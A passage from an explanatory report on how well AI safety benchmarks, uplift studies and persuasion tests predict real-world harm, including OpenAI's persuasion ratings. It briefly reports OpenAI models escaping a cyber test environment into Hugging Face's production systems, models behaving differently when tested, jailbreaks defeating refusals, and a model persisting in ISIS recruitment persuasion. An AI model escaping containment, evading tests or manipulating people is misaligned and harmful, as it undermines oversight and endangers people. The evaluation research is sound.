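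The choice of benchmark changes which models look safest. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed the three main tests, but on R-Judge it correctly labelled only 4% of the harmless records, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the skill to complete the tasks. R-Judge's main score also has a weakness, since a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would get 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

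The audit also shows that comparing only a few models can easily mislead. Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.02 between AgentHarm safety and the ability to recognise harmless records on R-Judge. On this scale, −1 means that two tests rank the models in opposite orders, 0 means no relation, and 1 means the same order. With seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which suggested that models better at one were worse at the other. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

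The strongest result was a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. It was based on 19 models, and the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the true relation could be weak or almost perfect. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so some agreement is expected. Persuasion tests can also disagree with one another.

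### Whether the ability works outside the test

Salaudeen and colleagues use "external validity" to mean whether a result carries over to other settings. A hacking exercise has a known solution and a clear moment of success. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), real tasks often have vague goals and results that are hard to measure, and their complicated settings are hard to reproduce in tests. A model might therefore do well on the exercises but fail in a company network with thousands of machines and twenty years of undocumented changes.

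Even with the faulty tasks removed, the airline test's scores can mislead. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, scored about the same. But when simulated customers pressed for refunds or upgrades that the rules didn't allow, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Only 13 of the 25 sound tasks involved that kind of pressure, whereas real customers would soon learn to apply it.

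Test scores can also understate real-world harm. A test may give a model one target and a fixed budget, while a criminal can try a thousand companies and concentrate on the weakest. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that models can hack real companies as well as test targets. During a cyber test, OpenAI's models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and got into Hugging Face's production systems. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank, calls this an early example of dangerous abilities and loss of control making each other worse.

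One break-in proves that the ability can work on a real network. We can't calculate a success rate from it without knowing how many comparable networks would have kept the models out. It is also weak evidence about biological threats. Musheno points out that a biological attacker still needs materials and laboratory work that a model cannot supply.

### Whether the model adds anything

A very capable model can still give an attacker little they didn't already have. If it explains a hacking technique that is on the first page of search results, the uplift is close to zero. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that red-teaming reports rarely include a comparison with what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) made a similar criticism of research on models that anyone can download.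 Studies without this comparison may be correct, but they can't show on their own that the models added to the risk.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend running a trial with at least three conditions: people working with their usual tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-only condition shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. Researchers measure uplift by dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people without it, so 1 means no uplift and 5 means a fivefold improvement.

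This ratio can be a poor guide to harm. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, and experts' from 10% to 12%. The ratio is 5 for the novices and 1.2 for the experts, but the model would add four successes per 1,000 novices and 20 per 1,000 experts. If the experts never succeeded without the model, the ratio would be infinite even if they rarely succeeded with it.

Musheno compares an attacker's resources, such as expertise, money, equipment and contacts, to the rungs of a ladder. A model can supply some of these, but whether that is enough depends on which ones the attacker lacks. Advice on troubleshooting an experiment is useless to someone without a laboratory but could be decisive for someone who lacks only experience. The average uplift across all users can therefore be small even when the uplift is large for the few who lack only what the model supplies.

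Ten releases in a row could add a great deal to what attackers can do, even if each model is only slightly better than the last. Each company might still find that its own model made little difference, because attackers could already use another that was almost as good.

### Whether attackers use it and get past its safeguards

Criminals have to choose this model over the alternatives. If a company monitors its users and suspends their accounts, a gang may prefer a weaker model that it can run on its own computers. An extortionist would lose money using even an excellent hacking model if it cost more to run than the victim would pay. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) cites research suggesting that tests of capability alone can misjudge risk, because they don't measure whether a model makes crime cheaper, easier to start or easier to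 scale up.

People who do choose the model then face refusals and filters, which work less well against persistent people than a single refusal rate suggests. Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5% in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse similar ones. OpenAI might also suspend the account after the third attempt. The attacker's real chance could therefore be much lower than 59%, or it could be higher if someone else has already published a jailbreak that works.

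How often people make harmful requests also matters. Yu and colleagues combined an older model's refusal rates with the frequency of such requests in a large collection of real conversations. The model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Hateful or toxic requests were also nearly three times as common in the real conversations. If the model had refused real users at the same rates, it would have answered a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a hateful or toxic one about once in 15,000.

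### Whether defences fail

An attack made with a model's help may still do no damage. Gekker and colleagues give the example of malicious code that basic security software detects before it causes any harm. A model that writes such code perfectly every time could earn a high score and still pose little threat to a well-monitored power station.

Defenders can use the models too. Musheno reports that after the intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. If AI helps companies find and repair flaws faster than it helps criminals exploit them, more capable models could reduce the total damage.

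The weakness in this reply is that defenders don't all improve at once. A large bank may repair a flaw overnight while a small hospital with one overworked technician leaves it open for months, and attackers can target the hospital. The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on the kind of misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* concluded in 2024 that open models were adding little risk in automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use them too. It found a considerable added risk from digitally altered sexual images, and few plausible defences against them.

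A test has predictive validity if its results forecast a later outcome. Establishing this for harm would require records of what happened after companies released models with different scores. Wang and colleagues compared their benchmarks with three outside measures: success in customer service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks. They acknowledge that none of these estimates harm in actual use.

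### Turning the premises into a sum

The same chain can be written as a formula:

added harm = attempts × share using the model × share getting past safeguards × rise in success rate × loss per success

The table applies it to three cases. All the numbers are invented.

| | Original case | Weaker safeguards | More capable model, stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks in a year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
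| Share using the model | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of those getting past safeguards | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| Rise in success rate | 3 percentage points | 3 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Added harm | $3.6 million | $10.8 million | $1.8 million |

In the original case, attackers try to use the model in 600 of the 2,000 attacks and get past its safeguards in 120. Raising the success rate of those 120 attacks by 3 percentage points adds an average of 3.6 successful attacks a year, which cost $3.6 million.

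If someone publishes a jailbreak and 60% get past the safeguards instead of 20%, the added harm triples to $10.8 million. The model's score on the hacking exercises stays the same because its ability hasn't changed. In the last column, the model is twice as useful to an attacker, but better safeguards cut the added harm to half the original figure.

The test score is evidence about only one factor in the formula, the rise in success rate. The evidence is rather indirect, because that rise also depends on the attacker's other tools and the victim's defences. Estimating the other factors requires data about crime, customers and safeguards.

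The formula leaves out some of the harm a model could add. It holds the number of attempts fixed, but a model may lead people to attack who would never have tried without it. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time without the model and 8% with it. If 100 newcomers attack with its help, eight succeed and cause $8 million in losses. That is more than twice the added harm in the original case, because a newcomer's entire 8% chance of success is added risk, while an existing attacker's chance rises by only three percentage points. The formula also misses any extra damage the model adds to attacks that would have succeeded anyway.

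Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the attackers who are best at getting past safeguards may also choose the richest victims. If those victims lose $5 million each, the original case costs $18 million, even if the average loss across all attacks is still $1 million. The problem is worse in biology, where attempts are very rare and a single success could be catastrophic. The estimate then multiplies a tiny number by an enormous one, and a modest disagreement about either can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

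Researchers have put real estimates into models of this kind, for example in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that companies base their thresholds for misuse on expected harm.

### How much a rating should change a forecast

A rating can be useful evidence even if nobody has estimated every term in the formula, as long as it appears much more often when harm is going to rise than when it isn't. The ratio of those two frequencies is called the likelihood ratio.

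Suppose 20 out of 100 models will be followed by a rise in harm. A forecaster who doesn't yet know a model's rating should then put the chance of a rise at 20%. Suppose also that companies give a High rating to 90% of the models that precede a rise and to 80% of those that don't.

| | Rated High | Not rated High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harm does not rise | 64 | 16 | 80 |
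| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Of the 82 models rated High, 18 precede a rise in harm. That is about 22%, only two percentage points above the forecast without the rating. The rating adds little because 80% of the harmless models get it, as well as 90% of the dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90% divided by 80%, or 1.125, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the rating carried no information.

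If companies gave a High rating to only 10% of the models that don't precede a rise, the likelihood ratio would be 9, and a High rating would raise the forecast from 20% to about 69%. The improvement would come entirely from fewer false alarms, since the share of dangerous models rated High would stay the same.

Precautionary ratings, such as Astra's High in biology, probably lower the likelihood ratio, because a company that rates cautiously accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous models.

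A correct rating can also look wrong because the company acted on it. Suppose a company correctly rates a model High, adds strong safeguards, and no attacks follow. In the table, this counts as a case where the rating appeared and harm did not rise, even though the rating may be the reason it didn't. A weak relation between ratings and later harm therefore can't show by itself that the ratings were useless. But a company also can't credit its safeguards for every year without attacks, since perhaps nobody would have attacked anyway. To tell whether the safeguards prevented attacks, researchers would need to know about blocked attempts or compare similar models with different safeguards.

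### What follows from a low score

In the invented table, the lack of a High rating is more informative than a High rating. Harm rises after two of the 18 models without a High rating, so the forecast chance of a rise falls from 20% to 11%. Whether low scores are more trustworthy than high ones depends on how often companies miss a dangerous ability.

Arguing from a low score to safety seems to take fewer steps than arguing from a high score to danger, because if a model can't help with an attack, it doesn't matter who uses it or how good the safeguards are. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an "inability argument", in which the model poses no unacceptable risk because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

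It is hard to prove that a model can't do something. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that breaks into a computer without cheating has shown it can do at least that, but one that fails might succeed with better tools. In an older example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type in a security benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt.

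Tests may be able to rule out some misuse. If skilled testers spend months on a model with its refusals removed and fail to draw out a dangerous ability, an amateur is unlikely to do better. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could, in principle, rule out misuse by particular attackers if the testers were better than those attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, but they doubt that current testing meets this condition, especially against states. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful ability.

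A convincing inability argument therefore needs evidence that the testers tried at least as hard as a plausible attacker would, that refusals didn't cause the failures, and that the tests covered the main routes to harm. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also warns about circular reasoning, in which someone designs a test on the assumption that AI lacks an ability and then cites the result as proof that AI lacks it.

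Even if a model really can't complete an attack alone, it may still help a person do so. It might do nine steps out of ten and get stuck on one that the person finds easy. Trials with people can test for this help, known as uplift, but a trial may find no significant difference just because it has too few participants. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how much uplift would be worrying, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. To claim that a model is safe, researchers should then show that any uplift falls below that level.

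A high score needs less supporting evidence to show ability. Once a check of the logs has ruled out cheating, the main uncertainty is how well the model would do against harder targets. But forecasting harm from the score still requires evidence about uplift, attackers' access and victims' defences.

Low scores also go out of date, because a model that failed a test in March may pass it in September with the same weights and better software around it. High scores don't have this problem, since better tools won't remove an ability the model has already shown. A company that relies on a low score therefore has to keep repeating the test for as long as people can use the model.

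## What persuasion scores measure

Between December 2023 and April 2025, OpenAI also rated its models for persuasion by comparing them with human persuaders. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model was rated Low if its writing was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. It was Medium if it matched typical human efforts, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. It was High if it matched a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

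OpenAI was worried about how cheaply a model could persuade people, as well as how skillfully. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, but a model can produce persuasive content at or below its own skill level for almost nothing. OpenAI compared a model rated Medium to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. Its rules at the time allowed it to release only models rated Medium or lower after safeguards, so a High rating could have blocked a release.

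### Forum arguments and con artists

One test in OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, published in January 2025, used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum, then had its models reply to the same posts. People rated the replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. A model's score was the chance that a random reply from the model got a higher rating than a random human reply. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored roughly 80% to 90%.

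These scores measure how persuasive replies looked to raters, who may never have held the opinion being challenged. On the forum, the person who posted the opinion decides whether a reply has changed it. The scores therefore don't show that the models changed more minds than people did. A model can also score 85% without matching the best human writers. This would happen if all its replies earned a 4, while 85% of human replies earned less and the rest earned a 5.

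In two other tests, one model tried to manipulate another. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who tries to get money from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100 and is instructed to spend it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model and recorded the number of payments and the amount of money paid. In MakeMeSay, the model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without saying it first. The model loses if GPT-4o can identify the word afterwards.

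The table combines results from the o3-mini card with those from OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* and *GPT-4.5 System Card*, both from February 2025. Deep research was a tool for writing long research reports, and OpenAI tested it without web browsing for these results.

| Model | Conversations with a payment | Share of all the money | MakeMeSay wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, before safety training | 79% | 9% | 73% |
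| Deep research | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | 57% | Less than 21% | 72% |

In OpenAI's payment test, which model ranks first depends on whether the score counts payments or money. The early o3-mini got paid most often, but received an average of only about $11 per payment. Deep research took the most money, averaging about $58 per payment if OpenAI used the same runs to measure how often it was paid and how much it took. GPT-4.5 often asked for just $2 or $3, which got it many payments but less money overall. But deep research did worse than GPT-4o at the codeword game, so two manipulation tests from the same company, with the same target, ranked the models differently.

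### How OpenAI arrived at Medium

OpenAI's reasons for the rating changed from model to model.

| Model | Persuasion rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Borderline Medium for text, Low for voice | Text beat professional writing in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall; voice was no more persuasive than a person |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | Medium | Wrote about as persuasively as people, but did not outperform top human writers |
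| Deep research (February 2025) | Medium | Wrote impressive arguments, but was too slow and costly for mass campaigns |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Medium | Had the best results on MakeMePay and MakeMeSay |

For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI set its thresholds in advance and measured changes in people's political opinions. Measuring those changes is much closer to the definition of Medium than scoring a game between two models. The later GPT-4.5 card listed only the two games, both of which OpenAI labelled "contextual", and gave a one-sentence reason for the rating.

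OpenAI pointed out that a propagandist would probably prefer a cheaper and faster model than deep research. But speed and price affect how likely people are to misuse a model, not how persuasive it is. A slow and expensive model could still be High under the framework's definition.

The levels were also so far apart that a model could improve a great deal without changing its rating. Medium covered everything between an ordinary op-ed and a person who can sway a country. Ratings of forum replies, or donations from GPT-4o, probably could not have shown that a model had reached High.

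In both February cards, OpenAI also said it was reconsidering its approach, because real-world persuasion also depends on how people personalise content, distribute it and present it over time. The influence operations it had detected on its platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which none of its tests measured.

### Why OpenAI stopped rating persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework on April 15, 2025, saying it didn't meet the criteria for inclusion. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks an ability only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to harm that is severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI didn't say which of these criteria persuasion failed. The requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy is a likely candidate, since opinions often change slowly and can change back. Measurement is another,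 given the company's doubts about it two months earlier.

OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In place of the rating, it pointed to its rules against using its products for political manipulation, campaigning or lobbying. It also cited its investigations of misuse and its work on standards and state laws for tracing where AI content comes from. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

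The same update removed the Low and Medium levels for every area because they had not affected OpenAI's decisions in practice. The models' Medium ratings would therefore have disappeared even if OpenAI had kept persuasion on the list.

Several critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn thought the removal was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, or to people in authoritarian states, than to the average user. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were dropping risks just as their models approached them. The published ratings neither support nor rule out Bogen's suspicion, because the Medium rating covered such a wide range that a model's persuasive ability could rise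 a lot without changing its rating.

An AI safety researcher not affiliated with OpenAI anonymously defended the decision. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, since it is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Persuasion can also do good, as when a chatbot talks someone out of a conspiracy theory.

Because persuasion is hard to measure, it makes sense not to publish a rating that sounds precise. Dropping the subject from the framework is harder to justify, because the new version has a separate list of "research categories" for abilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. That list includes nuclear weapons but not persuasion, which appears only in parts of other entries, such as the social engineering a model might need to carry out a long cyberattack by itself.

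*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, objects to OpenAI treating persuasion as a "mundane and reversible" risk and argues that the threat won't stay that way. That prediction is probably the main point of disagreement. Monitoring and account bans are a sensible response if persuasion mostly means more propaganda and scams, but an investigation after release might come too late if a future model could talk almost anyone into almost anything.

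Google DeepMind, by contrast, added its level for harmful manipulation five months later. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also names harmful manipulation as a risk that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing. In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft of the code made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

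A company that commits to assessing manipulation still has to choose a test. If models rank very differently on the available tests, that choice could determine whether the company passes.

### Nine tests and fifteen models

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) directly compared nine published tests, including MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. The researchers, based at Ghent and Tilburg, ran all nine on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. In tests that needed these roles, GPT-4.1-mini played the person being persuaded and GPT-4o acted as the judge.

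The tests produce scores in different units, such as dollars or changes in opinion, so the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare how the tests ranked the models.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Model B | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| Model C | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |

For *n* models, the correlation between two tests is 1 − 6*S*/[*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two places. A and B swap places between tests 1 and 2, and C keeps its place, so the squares are 1, 1 and 0, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/24, or 0.5. Tests 1 and 3 put the models in opposite orders, so the squares are 4, 0 and 4, and the correlation is −1.

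The Ghent team left one test out of its main average because the results were too unreliable, partly due to a message-length limit that cut arguments short. The average correlation between the other eight tests was 0.25. As a rough guide, two tests with that correlation would put a random pair of models in the same order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The highest correlation between any two tests was 0.73. Across all nine tests, seven models came first at least once, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

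Random error in the scores doesn't explain why the tests agree so little. Each of the eight tests ranked the models in much the same order when the researchers split its questions in half, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation between tests only to 0.29. The average depends more on which models were tested. Allowing for that, its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.50, and even the upper end is below the 0.7 that researchers often expect between two measures of the same thing.

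Most of the agreement came from the weaker models, since most tests put the smallest ones near the bottom. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers. It was 0.00 among the five they reached through the developers' services, including the most capable, so the tests showed no overall agreement on the kind of models that safety frameworks and the European code are mainly about. With only five models, adding one or two could easily change the exact figure.

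### Where the disagreement comes from

The researchers sorted the tests into tests of rational persuasion, which openly uses arguments and evidence, and tests of manipulation, which relies on deception or other hidden influence. They also gave each model a general capability score, based on one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions. The last column shows how closely each persuasion test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by general capability.

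| Test | What the model has to do | Type | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim on a social or political issue | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one of two arguments | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
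| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Trick the listener into saying a codeword | Manipulative | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Con the listener out of money | Manipulative | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the listener of something untrue | Manipulative | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a group debate | Manipulative | Left out as unreliable |

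The Subjective Opinion test's ranking of the models was closer to their ranking by capability score than to their ranking on any other persuasion test. A more capable model should be better at arguing, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but someone who already knew the capability scores would learn little from the test about how the models rank. When the researchers removed the part of each test's ranking that capability predicted, the average correlation among the eight tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

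The five rational tests agreed moderately with one another (0.56). The three reliable manipulation tests did not agree with one another (0.03) or with the rational tests (0.06). This split is plausible but tentative, because the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight tests and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings tried.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every round of MakeMePay. The main analysis scored refusals and empty replies as zero, as if the model had tried and failed. When the researchers excluded them, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

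That understates the effect, because models can also decline without openly refusing. In False Claim, a model has to write paragraphs of misleading evidence for a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused, but it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. The fifteen models declined in one way or the other between 12% and 84% of the time, and those that declined most tended to have the lowest scores.

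Dementaviciute and colleagues then scored only the paragraphs that did support the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the listener with 91% of them, compared with 63% for the middle model. The test's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a model that often declines may decline the least believable claims and so be scored only on easier ones. Even so, the gap of 28 percentage points makes lack of skill an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's low overall score.

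### Ability and willingness to persuade

A persuasion score therefore combines how well a model persuades when it tries with how often it agrees to try. Suppose one model attempts every task and succeeds at 30%, while another attempts a third of them and succeeds at 90% of those. Both score 30%. A criminal can use the first as it is, though it usually fails, but the second is much more dangerous if someone jailbreaks it or retrains it to stop declining.

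Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measured models' willingness to attempt persuasion, whether or not the attempt worked. They wrote 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence, and instructed models to persuade a simulated user who began with little or no belief in the statement. A second AI model then checked whether each message was an attempt to persuade, and its judgements largely matched those of human annotators.

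Many models often argued for harmful things that they would refuse to help with directly. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept trying to persuade a simulated user to join ISIS after the user had refused. Jailbreaks made such attempts more common. A filter that blocks requests for practical help with terrorism could therefore miss a recruiter who uses the model only to persuade people.

Kowal and colleagues argue that failed attempts still matter, because the same message might work on someone more vulnerable, and a model can send it very cheaply to a huge number of people. That is a good reason to measure attempts, but a model that tries constantly and convinces nobody does little harm, so an estimate of risk needs both how often models try and how often they succeed. The experiment also measures only whether a model follows an explicit instruction to persuade, not how often it would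 start manipulating people without being told to.

A model's willingness to manipulate doesn't seem to be fixed either. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman and colleagues, 2026, discussed by Dementaviciute and colleagues) tested six models in six situations and ranked them in each by how often they manipulated. The average rank correlation between situations was 0.055, so knowing which models manipulated most in one situation was almost no help in predicting the order in another. The researchers concluded that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. A test of more than six models might show some pattern, but the result suggests that a single scenario isn't enough to certify a model as "not manipulative".

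Developers can separate ability from willingness more easily than outsiders because they can test helpful-only versions of their models. OpenAI did this with o3-mini and found that safety training led it to obtain fewer payments and less money in MakeMePay. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question and reporting refusals separately, including indirect ones. Without that information, a regulator can't tell whether a model with a low manipulation score is bad at manipulation or declined to try.

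### If the tests agreed

Even if the tests agreed more closely, their scores might not predict harm. All nine could rank the models identically because they all reward general capability, or because most of them use the same simulated listener, GPT-4.1-mini. Unlike a person targeted by a scam, that listener has no savings at risk and no relatives who might warn it. In earlier checks against human judgements, tests that score argument quality did well, but tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour had mixed results.

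A test could perfectly predict how people respond in a conversation and still not measure how a fraudster finds victims or whether a bank stops the transfer. The Ghent comparison doesn't include later outcomes, such as fraud losses or changes in votes, so it can't show whether any of the tests predicts harm.

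## Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to elections, propaganda and fraud

Researchers have also tested AI persuasion on people instead of simulated listeners. These experiments show fairly clearly that talking with an AI can change people's stated beliefs. It is much less clear how often this happens outside paid studies.

### Arguing about politics with a chatbot

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with one of 19 models. The researchers told the model which side to argue for, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points towards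 its side, and GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 points.

The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. But when the March version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

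Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. In the United States, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear gain from either tailored or interactive messages in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In the British experiments, however, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. The advantage of conversation may therefore depend on how researchers set up the conversation.

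Propagandists may not need the leading models that companies test and rate, which matters for anyone using those ratings to forecast propaganda. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and had a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

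### Debaters, canvassers and donations

Several of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three of four studies, the topic was one of ten British policy proposals. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

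| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | 13 to 14 points |

The researchers gave the debaters favourable conditions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two studies did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance.

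The AI's main advantage seems to be speed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the result may not carry over to settings where long replies are unwelcome, such as campaign text messages.

In the fourth study, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21p more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7p more. Donations of real money are better evidence than ratings on a scale, but the sum was small, participants had only just received it, and the charity was well known.

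### How quickly the effects fade

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 studies, the researchers contacted participants again that September, typically ten months after a conversation about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

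The effect on giving also faded. When the researchers offered the donation participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. The researchers hadn't originally planned the follow-up, and not everyone responded, but the AI still had a small lead over the human persuaders in changing opinions after they adjusted for dropouts.

These results make it unlikely that participants were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since that wouldn't explain a difference ten months later. They also suggest that one conversation does little to change someone's politics permanently. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it. This matters because OpenAI said in 2025 that the influence operations it had detected often relied on repeated exposure.

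### Asking people how they would vote

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to AI could persuade voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 adults talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It moved their preference by a couple of points on a 100-point scale. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The magazine also reported that many participants still felt persuaded a month later.

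A change in preference doesn't necessarily change a vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 on a scale where 100 means complete support for Trump will probably still vote for Harris. Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people whom they would vote for if the election were held that day.

| Election | Candidate | Rise in stated votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 percentage points |
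| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 percentage points |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 percentage points |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 percentage points |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 percentage points |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 percentage points |

Each figure compares people who heard the case for that candidate with people who heard the case for the rival, so it combines the effects of two opposing chatbots. Each chatbot alone had a smaller effect. The pro-Harris model raised the share of its users who said they would vote for her by 2.1 points, and the pro-Trump model raised Trump's share among its users by 1.4 points.

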